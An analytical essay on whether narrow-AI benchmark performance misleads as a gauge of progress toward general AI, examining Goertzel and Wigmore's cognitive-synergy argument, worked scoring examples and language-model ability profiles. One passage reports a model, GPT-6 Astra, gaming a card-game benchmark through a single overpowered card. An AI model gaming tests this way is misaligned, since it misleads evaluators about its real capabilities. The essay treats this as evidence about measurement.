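# Is narrow-AI performance on specific tasks a misleading gauge of progress toward general AI?

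## Narrow systems, partial general systems and the tests that compare them

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the range and adaptability of human intelligence. People trying to build AGI spend years on unfinished systems, and funders and sceptics want to know how far the work has come. One way to check is to give the unfinished system a task that narrow programs already do well and compare the scores. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), both engineers working on an AGI system, argued in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* that this comparison can mislead badly, because on any given test some simpler program will beat an incomplete general system.

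### Narrow AI and AGI

The usual example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues observe that Deep Blue could not apply its skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. They make the same point about Watson, the IBM program that beat two *Jeopardy!* quiz show champions in 2011. To move Watson into insurance or call-centre support, engineers would have had to rewrite much of it and score new data by hand.

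It is less clear where a "small family of tasks" ends. Some companies train models that control robots across many kinds of handling and sorting. Such a model is narrow beside a system that also drafts contracts, and broad beside Deep Blue. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that sorts AI systems into narrow and general and grades each by level, but they did not specify how many tasks separate the two, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

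*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to two independent origins. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, a co-author of the 2026 paper, suggested it in 2001 as the title of a book by Goertzel. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term caught on among researchers who felt that projects like Deep Blue had drawn the field away from its original aim.

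More definitions have appeared since. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and deliberately excludes physical skills and specialised professional know-how. A machine could meet either definition without meeting the other. Goertzel and Wigmore's "human-level AGI" is closer to the second.

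### Partial general systems and benchmarks

A partial general system is intended to be general but still lacks some of the abilities or parts that full generality requires. An example is a household robot that is designed to see, talk, plan and remember but cannot yet plan.

Large language models are a harder case. They learn from very large collections of text, and then from further training, to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many write good software, yet they do not form lasting memories as a person does. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models on ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-5, from 2025, got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. GPT-4, from 2023, also got zero there. Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language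 models as largely static and unable to acquire long-term capabilities. As Kumari (2026) explains in *AI amnesia*, chatbots that seem to remember a user depend on stored information that the surrounding software puts back into the model's input.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The research group Epoch AI built one to test for an ability that these models seem to lack, learning from practice. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), three leading models played an obscure card-based game, Earthborne Rangers, up to 30 times in a row. They had the rulebook and could take notes, and only the last fifth of the games counted toward the score. An experienced human player reached about 20 of 21 objectives. The models stayed far below that and showed no improvement with practice. Newer models started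 with higher scores than models from a year earlier, but they learned no more as they played. Epoch AI took the result as evidence that AI systems remain fairly limited by what their training covered. Someone who considers that limit very important could call a language model a narrow system with a very wide range. "Partial general system" still seems the better label, since the makers aim at generality and the missing ability can be identified.

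In an October 2026 update, Epoch AI reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached a perfect score on the same benchmark in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. This was partly gaming the test, which means scoring well by a method that works for that test and brings little general ability. Finding the card took some skill, but a perfect score obtained that way is weak evidence of a general capacity to learn from experience.

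Some sets of tests fit the definition of a benchmark only loosely. The scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues specifies which abilities to test and gives sample questions, but it has no fixed dataset. Testers may use the best evaluations available at the time, so two teams could follow the scheme faithfully and use different questions.

### Tests of arrival and measures of partial progress

Most of the famous tests in this field are meant to show whether human-level AGI has arrived. In the Turing test, a machine must pass for a human in a text conversation. In the robot college student test, which MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) credits to Goertzel, a robot must enrol at a university, take classes as human students do and earn a degree. The coffee test comes from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.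 A machine that fails one of these tests may be nearly there or may have barely begun, and the result is the same. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015) criticises the Turing test for giving an all-or-none signal that cannot distinguish "half way" from 10%.

Goertzel (2008) drew this distinction before the 2011 argument, writing in *AGI Intelligence Testing* that it is not so hard to tell when someone has achieved human-level AGI, but that judging incremental progress is "a much subtler matter". In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) again concluded that metrics for the achievement of human-level AGI may be relatively straightforward, while metrics for partial progress remain "controversial and problematic".

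The claim about arrival now looks too confident. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time and perhaps to that model. The ARC Prize Foundation, on whose benchmark the model had scored close to the maximum, responded that such a score does not prove AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Still, people who disagree about arrival are at least arguing about an event they can describe. Saying that a project is 25% or 75% of the way there also requires a scale, and nobody has an agreed one, for several reasons.

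Intelligence may have no natural unit. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that we may be able to compare things without being able to measure them. The ordering of systems by intelligence may be only partial. If one system is better at proofs and another at conversation, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent overall, let alone by how much.

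One can impose a scale, but the percentage then depends on how one combines the parts. Hendrycks and colleagues add up ten equally weighted scores and get 57% for GPT-5. Taking the square root of each score, averaging the roots and squaring the result penalises unevenness and gives 49%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives zero because the score for storing memories is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that the simple average hides imbalance, so that gains in a few narrow strengths can look like progress across the board. Choosing among these methods requires a claim about how intelligence works, specifically how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

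A scale also assumes that progress is gradual. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) questions this, arguing that AGI needs discoveries nobody has yet made. Once someone makes them, the remaining step might be small. Until then, work that seems to be getting closer to general intelligence may have a simpler explanation.

Goertzel's circle tried to deal with these problems most fully in a roadmap by Adams and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. Goertzel was one of its 12 authors. According to a participant's account published by the Foresight Institute, the group looked for tasks that a general intelligence could do and no hand-coded narrow AI could. Adams and colleagues judged a comprehensive, fine-grained measurement system for AGI "practically impossible" because human general intelligence is so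 heterogeneous. They also repeated a warning from the AI researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that an architecture that meets some of the requirements for AGI may not extend to the rest while still meeting the original ones.

Adams and colleagues instead offered a rough map of 14 areas of competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction, and seven scenarios in which to test them, including a preschool, a series of unfamiliar video games and the coffee test. If a system did well on tasks covering 25% of the areas, in several scenarios, its creators could claim interesting progress. At 50% they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could say they were almost there. Adams and colleagues say these percentages are not rigorous. They also warn that someone could pass a long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", a bundle of separate narrow programs with a simple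 mechanism for choosing among them.

The roadmap fits poorly with the 2011 argument, although Goertzel co-wrote both. Its rough percentages rest on the assumption that competences appear gradually as a system matures. According to the 2011 argument, a system with well over half of its essential parts might be able to do hardly anything. The two also differ on the coffee test. Adams and colleagues say it would be extremely difficult to cheat because the only economical way to pass is to build a robot with general learning skills. Goertzel and Wigmore list it among the tests that some researchers see as the heart of the problem and others think narrow methods could probably game. They add that the only way to find out is for many people to try hard for a long time.

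No agreed measure has emerged since. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that there was still no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI. They proposed comparing a system with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties and reporting a profile of its strengths and weaknesses. The profile doesn't show how much each weakness matters.

### OpenCog and large language models

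Goertzel and Wigmore were working on OpenCog, an open-source project for AI, language processing and cognitive robotics that Goertzel (2021) says he leads. They called it an "integrative proto-AGI system". Its design has several memory systems, each with its own learning process, and the designers expected general intelligence to come from these parts helping one another. An OpenCog with parts missing or poorly joined is the kind of partial general system described in the 2011 argument.

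Like OpenCog, today's large language models are meant to be general but are incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents that model as a single system for software engineering, web browsing, science and office work. It was built very differently from OpenCog. OpenAI attributes the model to advances in pre-training, in which a network learns from a very large body of data, and in reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for good results. Nobody designed separate parts for reasoning and language and then joined them. Researchers therefore have to test a language model to find its gaps, while OpenCog's builders could see from their plans which parts were missing.

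The contrast is less sharp for finished products. Burnell and colleagues note that a modern AI system combines a model with instructions, tools and sometimes the means to call on other AI systems. Software called a harness supplies these additions, and engineers do assemble it from parts. Goertzel and Wigmore also allowed that the effect they described might occur in systems with no separable components. Their argument could therefore apply to large language models, but evidence is needed to establish whether it does.

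### The question, and two ways of getting it wrong

If a specialised system beats a partial general system on a test, what does that show about the general system's progress?

Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* compares GPT-6 Astra with models built specially for robots on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. The best specialised models were better at precise movements, such as those needed to insert tubes into a rack. Astra excelled at tasks that required simple handling and some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It briefly had the highest average of all the models, but a couple more tasks of the kind it was weak at might have put another model first. Someone who saw only the precision tasks would have seen a general model lose to narrow ones, and would have had to decide what that meant for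 progress toward general AI.

When a general system loses to a narrow one on a test, people may wrongly conclude that the general system has made little progress. It may have gained abilities that the test doesn't measure or that will become useful only once other parts are in place. The opposite mistake is to treat the narrow system's win as a step toward AGI. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared AI research to a man who tries to reach the moon by climbing a tree and reports steady progress all the way to the top. That comparison can be unfair to narrow work. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Scientific American that many narrow goals, including game-playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence.

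Both mistakes treat the score on one task as a measure of the distance to general intelligence. The main subject here is the tendency to undervalue incomplete general systems, the mistake Goertzel and Wigmore warned against. Their warning is hard to apply because a project that was making no progress would also lose comparisons with narrow systems.

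## The 2011 argument, premise by premise

Goertzel and Wigmore published their argument as a short, informal essay on Goertzel's blog on 15 June 2011. They ask why partial progress toward AGI is so hard to test, and suggest that the difficulty may come from the nature of general intelligence rather than from a failure to think of the right test. Their reasoning has five steps, though they did not number them.

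1. With limited computing resources, general intelligence is "tricky", which means that it depends sensitively on the details of a system's construction.
2. One source of this trickiness is cognitive synergy. If human-level AGI needs ten parts that help one another, a system with eight of them works very badly and a system with six does almost nothing.
3. For any task, some system much simpler than a set of six of those parts does the task better than the six do.
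4. So some narrow AI program will pass any test of partial progress more easily than an incomplete AGI will.
5. So comparison with narrow AI on specific tasks "may be badly misleading" as a gauge of progress toward human-level AGI.

They add that AGI developers need not worry much about producing compelling intermediate results. They call their arguments qualitative, writing "We haven't proved anything here", and hope that a future science of AGI will contain formal theorems along the same lines. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), Goertzel restated cognitive synergy in the language of category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them. He hoped this would be a step toward proving such theorems.

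### Trickiness

Goertzel and Wigmore call a property of a whole system tricky if its existence "depends sensitively on the particulars of the underlying system". Whether a car starts is tricky, because removing one small part, such as an ignition wire, can prevent it from starting. The car's weight is not tricky, because removing a small part changes it only slightly.

The condition about limited resources matters because a real machine can't try every possible method, so its performance depends on how well its designers chose and combined the ones it uses. With unlimited computing power, it could try them all, and clever design would hardly matter. In the comments below the essay, Goertzel wrote that completely general intelligence would require infinite computing power.

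In the same comments, Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who had made a similar argument, described the problem as a relation between the space of possible designs and the space of possible behaviours. Engineers would like a small improvement in behaviour to require only a small change in design. Where intelligence is tricky, a slightly better system may have a very different design, which engineers may never find by adjusting the one they have. Loosemore expected this to happen within individual parts as well as between them. Goertzel agreed, and said that most of OpenCog's modules had some internal trickiness.

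This makes it risky to measure progress by counting parts. A system could have all ten and still do almost nothing because one needs retuning, and its builders would not know how much work was left.

### Cognitive synergy

The OpenCog team was working from a design called CogPrime. Goertzel's *CogPrime Overview* (2012) describes cognitive synergy as an arrangement in which processes that handle different kinds of memory can help one another when they get stuck.

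Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2013), in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1*, imagine a robot solving a problem with two components, neither of which could solve it alone. The robot is at a preschool and has to predict whether a new playmate, Bob, will become a regular visitor. Its reasoning component tries several inferences, but none gives a confident answer, so it passes the problem to a second component, which learns procedures from examples. That component compares past visitors and finds that older males wearing ties tend not to come back. If Bob is an older male in a tuxedo, the rule does not quite cover him, but the reasoning component can infer that a tuxedo is a similar kind of formal dress and extend the rule.

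The ten-part illustration generalises from cases like this. Goertzel and Wigmore say the reality is almost surely less strict, and that no AGI theorist has proposed ten parts that are both necessary and sufficient. Another design might have seven parts and work very badly with five. They compare two-thirds of an AGI to two-thirds of a human brain, which may also be of little use. Whether the performance of real systems drops so steeply when parts are missing is an empirical question, and the essay gives no measurements.

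Cognitive synergy explains why an unfinished general system would get a low score, but not why a narrow program would get a higher one. If every other program also did badly at the task, a six-part system could rank first with a very low score.

### The simpler rival

Goertzel and Wigmore therefore add the claim that a simpler rival program exists for every task. They call the combination "tricky cognitive synergy" and acknowledge that it is much stronger than cognitive synergy. The name is a little confusing, because the added claim is about other programs, not how sensitive the general system is to the way it is built.

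Goertzel and Wigmore give two reasons to believe this premise. Parts intended for an integrated AGI may be harder to build than parts intended for a simpler system, and they may also have to be more complicated. Besides solving its own problem, a part of an integrated system needs the flexibility to deal with many other parts. They say this matches their experience with one project, OpenCog, where fitting a process tightly to the others took more work than preparing a similar process for use by itself, but they give no figures.

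Goertzel's favourite example from CogPrime illustrates the claim. A teacher asks a robot to use blocks to build something the teacher has not seen before. After a few false starts, the robot builds a "car man" with four wheels, a chassis, a torso, arms and a head. According to Goertzel, this simple exchange would involve nearly all of CogPrime's processes, so it is hard to test the design meaningfully until almost the whole system exists. Yet he also says that a narrow program could do the same things much more simply.

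The two reasons aren't enough to establish tricky cognitive synergy, though Goertzel and Wigmore write that it would be true if both reasons were. The reasons concern effort and complexity, while the claim also concerns performance. A stand-alone speech recogniser may well be simpler than one designed to work inside OpenCog, but it doesn't follow that any simple program can find the coffee in a stranger's kitchen. That would also require the task to have a reasonably good simple solution, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

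The disagreement extends to all four of the essay's example tests:

- **Making coffee in an unfamiliar house.** In the version that Adams and colleagues describe, the robot knocks, explains itself to the householder, finds the kitchen, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions but may not have physical help.
- **Understanding a story.** The system reads or watches a story and answers questions about it, some of them abstract.
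- **Passing the elementary school reading curriculum.** This includes picture books, and in some of those the pictures carry most of the story.
- **Learning an arbitrary video game.** The system learns from experience alone, or from experience and written instructions.

The coffee test shows why the matter is hard to settle in advance. Adams and colleagues accept that builders could give the robot a database of every coffeemaker on the market, but they think programming the movements for each machine would be prohibitively expensive because kitchens and containers vary so much. That judgement about cost could change.

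Taken literally, the claim about simpler systems also conflicts with Goertzel and Wigmore's view that the Turing test and graduation from university are broadly sensible tests of a finished AGI. If a much simpler system could accomplish any task, it could pass those tests too, and they would no longer be tests of AGI. The claim makes more sense if the simpler system only has to do better than the six parts and need not succeed at the task. A chatbot with a stock of evasive answers might fool more judges than six-tenths of an AGI would, and still fail the Turing test.

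Goertzel's remarks about two competitions fit this weaker reading. The Loebner Prize was a contest based on the Turing test, and the Hutter Prize rewards better text compression. In the comments, Goertzel said that entrants could make moderate progress in either contest by gaming it, but that dramatic progress was extremely hard and there might be no feasible route between the two.

### A worked example

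An example with invented numbers, not taken from the essay, makes the argument easier to check. Suppose that a complete AGI has ten parts, that its abilities come from parts working in pairs, and that a system's score on every task is the share of the 45 possible pairs it has. A system with six parts has 15 pairs and scores 33%, one with seven has 21 and scores 47%, and one with eight has 28 and scores 62%. In general, a system with *n* parts scores *n*(*n* − 1)/90.

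Now suppose that a specialised rival scores 50% on its own task, and a funder asks each year whether the general system beats it. The answer stays no through the seventh part, when 70% of the parts are in place, and becomes yes with the eighth. A funder who judged progress by these answers would think the project had achieved nothing for most of its history and then suddenly succeeded.

This version of synergy is milder than the one in the essay, where a system with six or seven parts can hardly do anything. In a steeper version, each ability depends on a group of five parts. Ten parts form 252 such groups, and the score is the share of these groups that the system has. For comparison, the table also shows a system without synergy, in which each part contributes 10%.

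| Parts in place | No synergy | Pairs | Groups of five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 50% | 22% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 60% | 33% | 2% |
| 7 | 70% | 47% | 8% |
| 8 | 80% | 62% | 22% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The system without synergy overtakes the same 50% rival when it gains its sixth part. The system that depends on groups of five ties with the rival at nine parts and overtakes it at ten. Its scores also come closest to the essay's description. With six parts, it would get about one question right on a 50-question test, which a tester could easily mistake for luck.

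### Which steps follow

The conclusion that narrow programs will win depends on the claim about simpler rivals. Trickiness and cognitive synergy make that claim more plausible, since a very weak general system is easy to beat, but they do not establish it. Even if the claim is true, the rest of the argument has gaps.

One gap in the argument is that the claim is about a system with six of its ten parts, but Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that a simpler program would beat any partially complete system. In the version with pairs, a program that scores 50% beats the six-part system but loses to the eight-part one. They could close the gap by claiming that a simpler program beats even a nine-part system, but that would require a further argument, because a nine-part system might be quite capable.

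The inference from single tasks to a test made of many tasks is also too quick. A different simple program might win each task, but winning the whole test would take one program or a bundle of programs, and a large enough bundle may not be simpler than six parts of an AGI. Goertzel conceded in the comments that a wide variety of tasks, kept secret beforehand, might prevent this kind of gaming, although such a test would be complicated to run. That concession is hard to reconcile with the essay's statement about "any test".

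Showing that someone could game a test requires only that a simpler winner be possible, but predicting that OpenCog will lose next year's contest requires an actual program that beats it. An unfinished general system might win on a task that no specialist has worked on, because it would have no serious competitor. If parts for narrow systems really are easier to build, specialists will probably have built good programs wherever there is enough money or prestige to attract them, but that is a guess about incentives.

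Possible rivals make victories harder to interpret too. If an unfinished general system wins, a sceptic can reply that a much simpler program would have done as well, so the win doesn't show much general ability. Someone who has examined the winning system can judge the win better, because they know how it got its answers. Goertzel and Wigmore accept that passing a test with a particular architecture can imply progress if one accepts certain theoretical assumptions about AGI, but they doubt that a test could show this to people who don't share those assumptions.

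*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* goes further than the 2011 argument, which concerns only unfinished AGI. It argues that a correct answer can never show that general intelligence produced it, an objection that would also apply to a finished AGI.

Goertzel clarified the limits of the 2011 claim in the comments. He wrote that it is quite possible to measure progress within a given approach to AGI, but hard to find a measure that looks only at what a system accomplishes and requires no knowledge of its internals or belief in its principles. *CogPrime Overview* similarly says that the team didn't need a test that would convince sceptics to assess its own work.

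When Goertzel and colleagues reprinted the essay in their 2013 book, they changed the practical advice to match, now saying that developers should not worry much about intermediate results that would be "compelling to skeptical observers". The narrower advice is easier to defend, but it leaves outsiders relying on the builders' confidence in their own design. That invites the charge that no result could ever count against the builders.

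The largest gap in the argument is the step from losing a contest to showing no measurable improvement. In the version with pairs, the general system loses with six parts and again with seven, but its score rises from 33% to 47%. The funder could see this improvement by looking at the scores instead of asking who won. Real evaluations can also show improvement without comparing a system to a narrow rival. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* notes that GPT-4 scored 27% on the ten-ability scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, less than half of GPT-5's later score.

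Losses can also be informative. In the version with pairs, losing to the 50% rival shows that the general system has at most seven parts. If the funder compared the general system with four rivals, scoring 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, it would overtake them when it gained its fourth, sixth, eighth and ninth parts, so a series of contests would track its development fairly well. The comparison is most misleading when there is a single strong rival and the funder records only wins and losses.

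So the warning about comparisons requires only a strong enough rival. The advice not to worry about intermediate results also requires the general system's own scores to stay so low for so long that nobody can learn much from them. In the invented example, this happens when abilities depend on groups of five parts, but not when they depend on pairs.

*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) makes a similar claim in absolute terms, that early AGI systems will "by definition do very poorly on existing narrow benchmarks". That cannot be settled by definition, because whether a particular benchmark depends on the missing abilities is a question of fact. The paper argues more persuasively that developers under pressure to show quick results may work out the solution to a benchmark themselves and put it into the program, without making the program any better at solving problems.

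A system's own scores are still hard to use in practice. Tom Michael, a commenter on the essay who worked in neuropsychological assessment, pointed out that a complex ability like planning depends on several processes, so a poor result does not show which one has failed. Simpler tasks would help to locate the fault. But narrow programs are also most likely to do well on simple tasks, so an unfinished AGI would look worst beside them on the tests most useful to its builders.

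### The cost of generality alone

A simpler rival could exist for every task even if cognitive synergy were false. Suppose each part adds 10% independently, as in the first column of scores, and the specialised rival scores 95%. The general system loses with six parts and with nine, and wins only when complete. The rival leads until then because its makers could devote all their effort and computing power to one task.

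There are ordinary reasons to expect a general system to score lower than a specialised one on a specific task. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper about evaluating awareness in artificial systems, says that specialised systems are often more efficient, especially at scale, and that general ones risk being more complex, more opaque and less predictable. This supports the claim that specialised systems are cheaper to run more than the claim that they score higher. Goertzel and colleagues give a more basic reason in the 2013 book. Any real system has limited time and memory, so even one with vast general intelligence will be more efficient at some kinds of learning than at others.

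If that is right, even a finished AGI may lose some contests to narrow systems, as people already do. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any mathematician, but nobody concludes that the mathematician lacks general intelligence.

Generality need not reduce performance much on every benchmark. Theorists have proved, roughly, that no problem-solving method is better than another on average across all possible problems (the "no free lunch" results). *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) points out that AI benchmarks do not sample all possible problems. They limit the difficulty and the resources required, and many use games that people designed for other people. Some systems can be better than others overall on such tests, and the paper cites a video game benchmark where researchers observed this. A system with the best overall record might still lose each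 game to a specialist in that game. Only actual contests can establish how often this happens and for how long.

If the argument rests only on the premise that a general system does worse on a given task than a specialized one, the essay's warning about comparisons still holds. The general system loses to the 95% rival whether it has one part or nine, so the loss is very weak evidence of how complete it is. The warning is arguably more secure on this basis, because it no longer depends on a disputed theory of how intelligence works. But the advice about intermediate results no longer holds, because the system's own score rises by ten points with every part, and two-thirds of an AGI can do about two-thirds of what a whole one can. A project with no interim results would therefore need to explain why it had none.

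On an AGI mailing list, Russell Wallace suggested a less discouraging answer to the original puzzle. He argued that a single test is of little use simply because an AGI must be good at many things, and that a compound test of many different tasks would be somewhat reliable. On this view, researchers can measure partial progress better by testing more widely. But if Goertzel and Wigmore are right about synergy, wider testing would mostly produce more low scores until the system was nearly complete.

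## Does a general system with missing parts perform badly?

Goertzel and Wigmore predicted that a general system would perform very badly with only a few of its essential parts missing, but they offered no measurements. Since then, Goertzel has formally defined cognitive synergy, testers have scored language models one ability at a time, and engineers have removed parts from AI agents to measure how much worse they perform. An agent is a language model with software that lets it act in steps, for example by searching the web, then deciding what to do next.

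### A formal definition of synergy

*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* describes a mind as a set of processes that move a system from one state to another. One might be logical inference, and another might be evolutionary learning, which varies candidate programs and keeps those that work best. A process is stuck when it can find no step that would probably bring the system much closer to its goals, so continuing would waste the system's limited time and memory. Two processes have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. The more often this happens, the greater their synergy.

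When one process gets stuck, another that can still make progress may be able to free it. Suppose a system has concluded that Bob is nice and needs to conclude that he is helpful. Inference alone might reach that conclusion, but only with a lot of computation. The system might need less if it translates the problem into the form that evolutionary learning uses, lets that process find the answer, and translates the answer back. Goertzel conjectures that this detour will often take less computation than the direct route when the two processes have synergy. He also expects such processes to be similar enough that translation takes little computation, but different enough that they don't get stuck on the same problems.

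Goertzel doesn't prove any of these conjectures. He calls his arguments about synergy in his own design "hand-wavy" and says that nobody had yet systematically studied the synergy between two of the design's methods for forming new concepts. The formal account defines what synergy would be but doesn't show that real general intelligence works this way.

The definition also counts some cases that don't look like synergy. Two processes score high if there are many problems on which exactly one of them gets stuck, even if they can't help each other. A chess program and a translation program installed on the same computer would score high. Comparing the time and computing resources used by the detour with those used by the direct route is a better test of whether one process helps another, but someone would have to measure them in a running system.

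The definition also doesn't predict how badly a system will do without one of its parts. That can depend heavily on the length of the task. Suppose two processes each get stuck on 10% of the steps in a task, independently of each other, and either one can always free the other. Together they get stuck on only 1% of steps. Removing one of them lowers the chance of completing a single step from 99% to 90%, which a tester might barely notice. But if a task has 50 steps and one failure ruins it, the chance of success falls from 61% to about 0.5%. The two processes could therefore seem almost independent of each other on short tasks, even though either one alone would rarely finish a long task.

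### Brain injury and small changes in design

Tom Michael, the commenter with experience of neuropsychological assessment, found the idea of synergy familiar from working with people who had brain injuries. Some symptoms, such as confabulation, in which a person produces false memories without meaning to deceive, can result from damage to one very small area. But planning and working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, can fail after damage to any of several areas, because those areas all have to work together.

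This supports part of the synergy premise, because some important abilities do depend on many parts. It doesn't support the prediction that the whole system will be nearly useless, since a person who can no longer organise a week may still talk, read and recognise friends. Michael also noted that neuropsychologists can divide self-control and decision-making into many parts that injury affects separately.

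An unfinished AI also differs from an injured brain. The brain developed with all its parts in place, and the surviving areas may have come to rely on the lost one. The builders of an unfinished AI can design its existing parts to work without the missing ones, at least for a while. Another difference, which Goertzel pointed out in reply to Michael, is that researchers can look inside an AI system, make small adjustments and watch the effects.

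Richard Loosemore doubted that small adjustments would always be enough, because small changes in a system's mechanism might not produce small changes in its behaviour. He expected that tuning would often fail to improve the system and nobody would know why. He proposed staying close to the design of the human mind, because he thought evolution had found, by trial and error, a region of possible designs where small changes bring small improvements. Goertzel was more confident that careful design followed by tuning would work.

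The success of language model training is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Loosemore's point. Training makes a huge number of small changes to a network's numerical settings, each intended to reduce its errors slightly. It would fail if small changes usually had wild effects, but it works in networks that resemble the human brain only loosely. This shows that a model's average error responds smoothly to small changes, though a particular ability might still appear or vanish abruptly.

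### Language models with missing abilities

Language models are the best-documented general systems with large gaps. The ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on cognitive tests. The table gives each score out of ten.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
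|---|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
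| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing sound | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored above zero on six of the ten abilities, and many people used it to draft text, translate and write software. This does not fit the steep version of the synergy premise, under which GPT-4 should have been able to do hardly anything if the ten abilities were the ten parts in the essay's illustration.

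The abilities, however, are categories of test rather than parts in the essay's sense, and a single mechanism in the network may contribute to several of them. A zero is also a coarse score. GPT-4 got no points for on-the-spot reasoning because it did too poorly on every test in that category, but it may still have had some ability to reason. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for any newer model.

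Language models can function despite missing abilities partly because they can use other abilities instead. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". A model that can't store new memories can work from a very large text input, such as all the code in a software project. A model that recalls facts unreliably can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such workarounds as brittle. Long inputs take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and don't work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

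The line between a workaround and a real ability is hard to draw. GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that lets it work through a problem in writing before it answers, which also uses a strength in language to make up for a weakness elsewhere. People do the same when they take notes. Such substitutes matter for the synergy premise because a missing part does less damage if another part can do some of its work, even inefficiently.

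Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards synergy. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, and note that many tasks combine abilities, such as understanding a film, which takes vision, hearing and working memory. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired if it stored no memories, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

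The total is also a poor guide to how much work remains, because two abilities that are each ten points short could require very different amounts of research. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the gaps by the advance needed to close them. Some may need only routine engineering, while others may need a breakthrough like the one behind the first reasoning models of 2024, or a change as large as the arrival of pretrained Transformers, the networks on which modern language models are based.

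### Combining uneven scores

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* tries to build the idea of bottlenecks into the total. It replaces the simple average with a generalised mean. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is

*M* = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

The number *p* sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When *p* is 1, the result is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. When *p* is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of 1/*s* for all the scores. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

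A system that scores 80 on nine abilities and 5 on the tenth has an arithmetic mean of (9 × 80 + 5)/10, or 72.5. Its geometric mean is the tenth root of 80⁹ × 5, or about 61, and its harmonic mean is 10/(9/80 + 1/5), or 32. A system that scores 65 on all ten abilities has a mean of 65 by all three methods, so the uneven system ranks higher by the arithmetic mean and lower by the other two.

| System | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
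|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nine abilities at 80, one at 5 | 72.5 | 61 | 32 |
| All ten abilities at 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| GPT-4, as published | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5, as published | 58 | 16 | 0 |

The last two rows come from *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which uses a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%. To get a single score, the paper averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. On this measure GPT-5 is still far from AGI, but its relative improvement over GPT-4 is larger than it is on the arithmetic mean.

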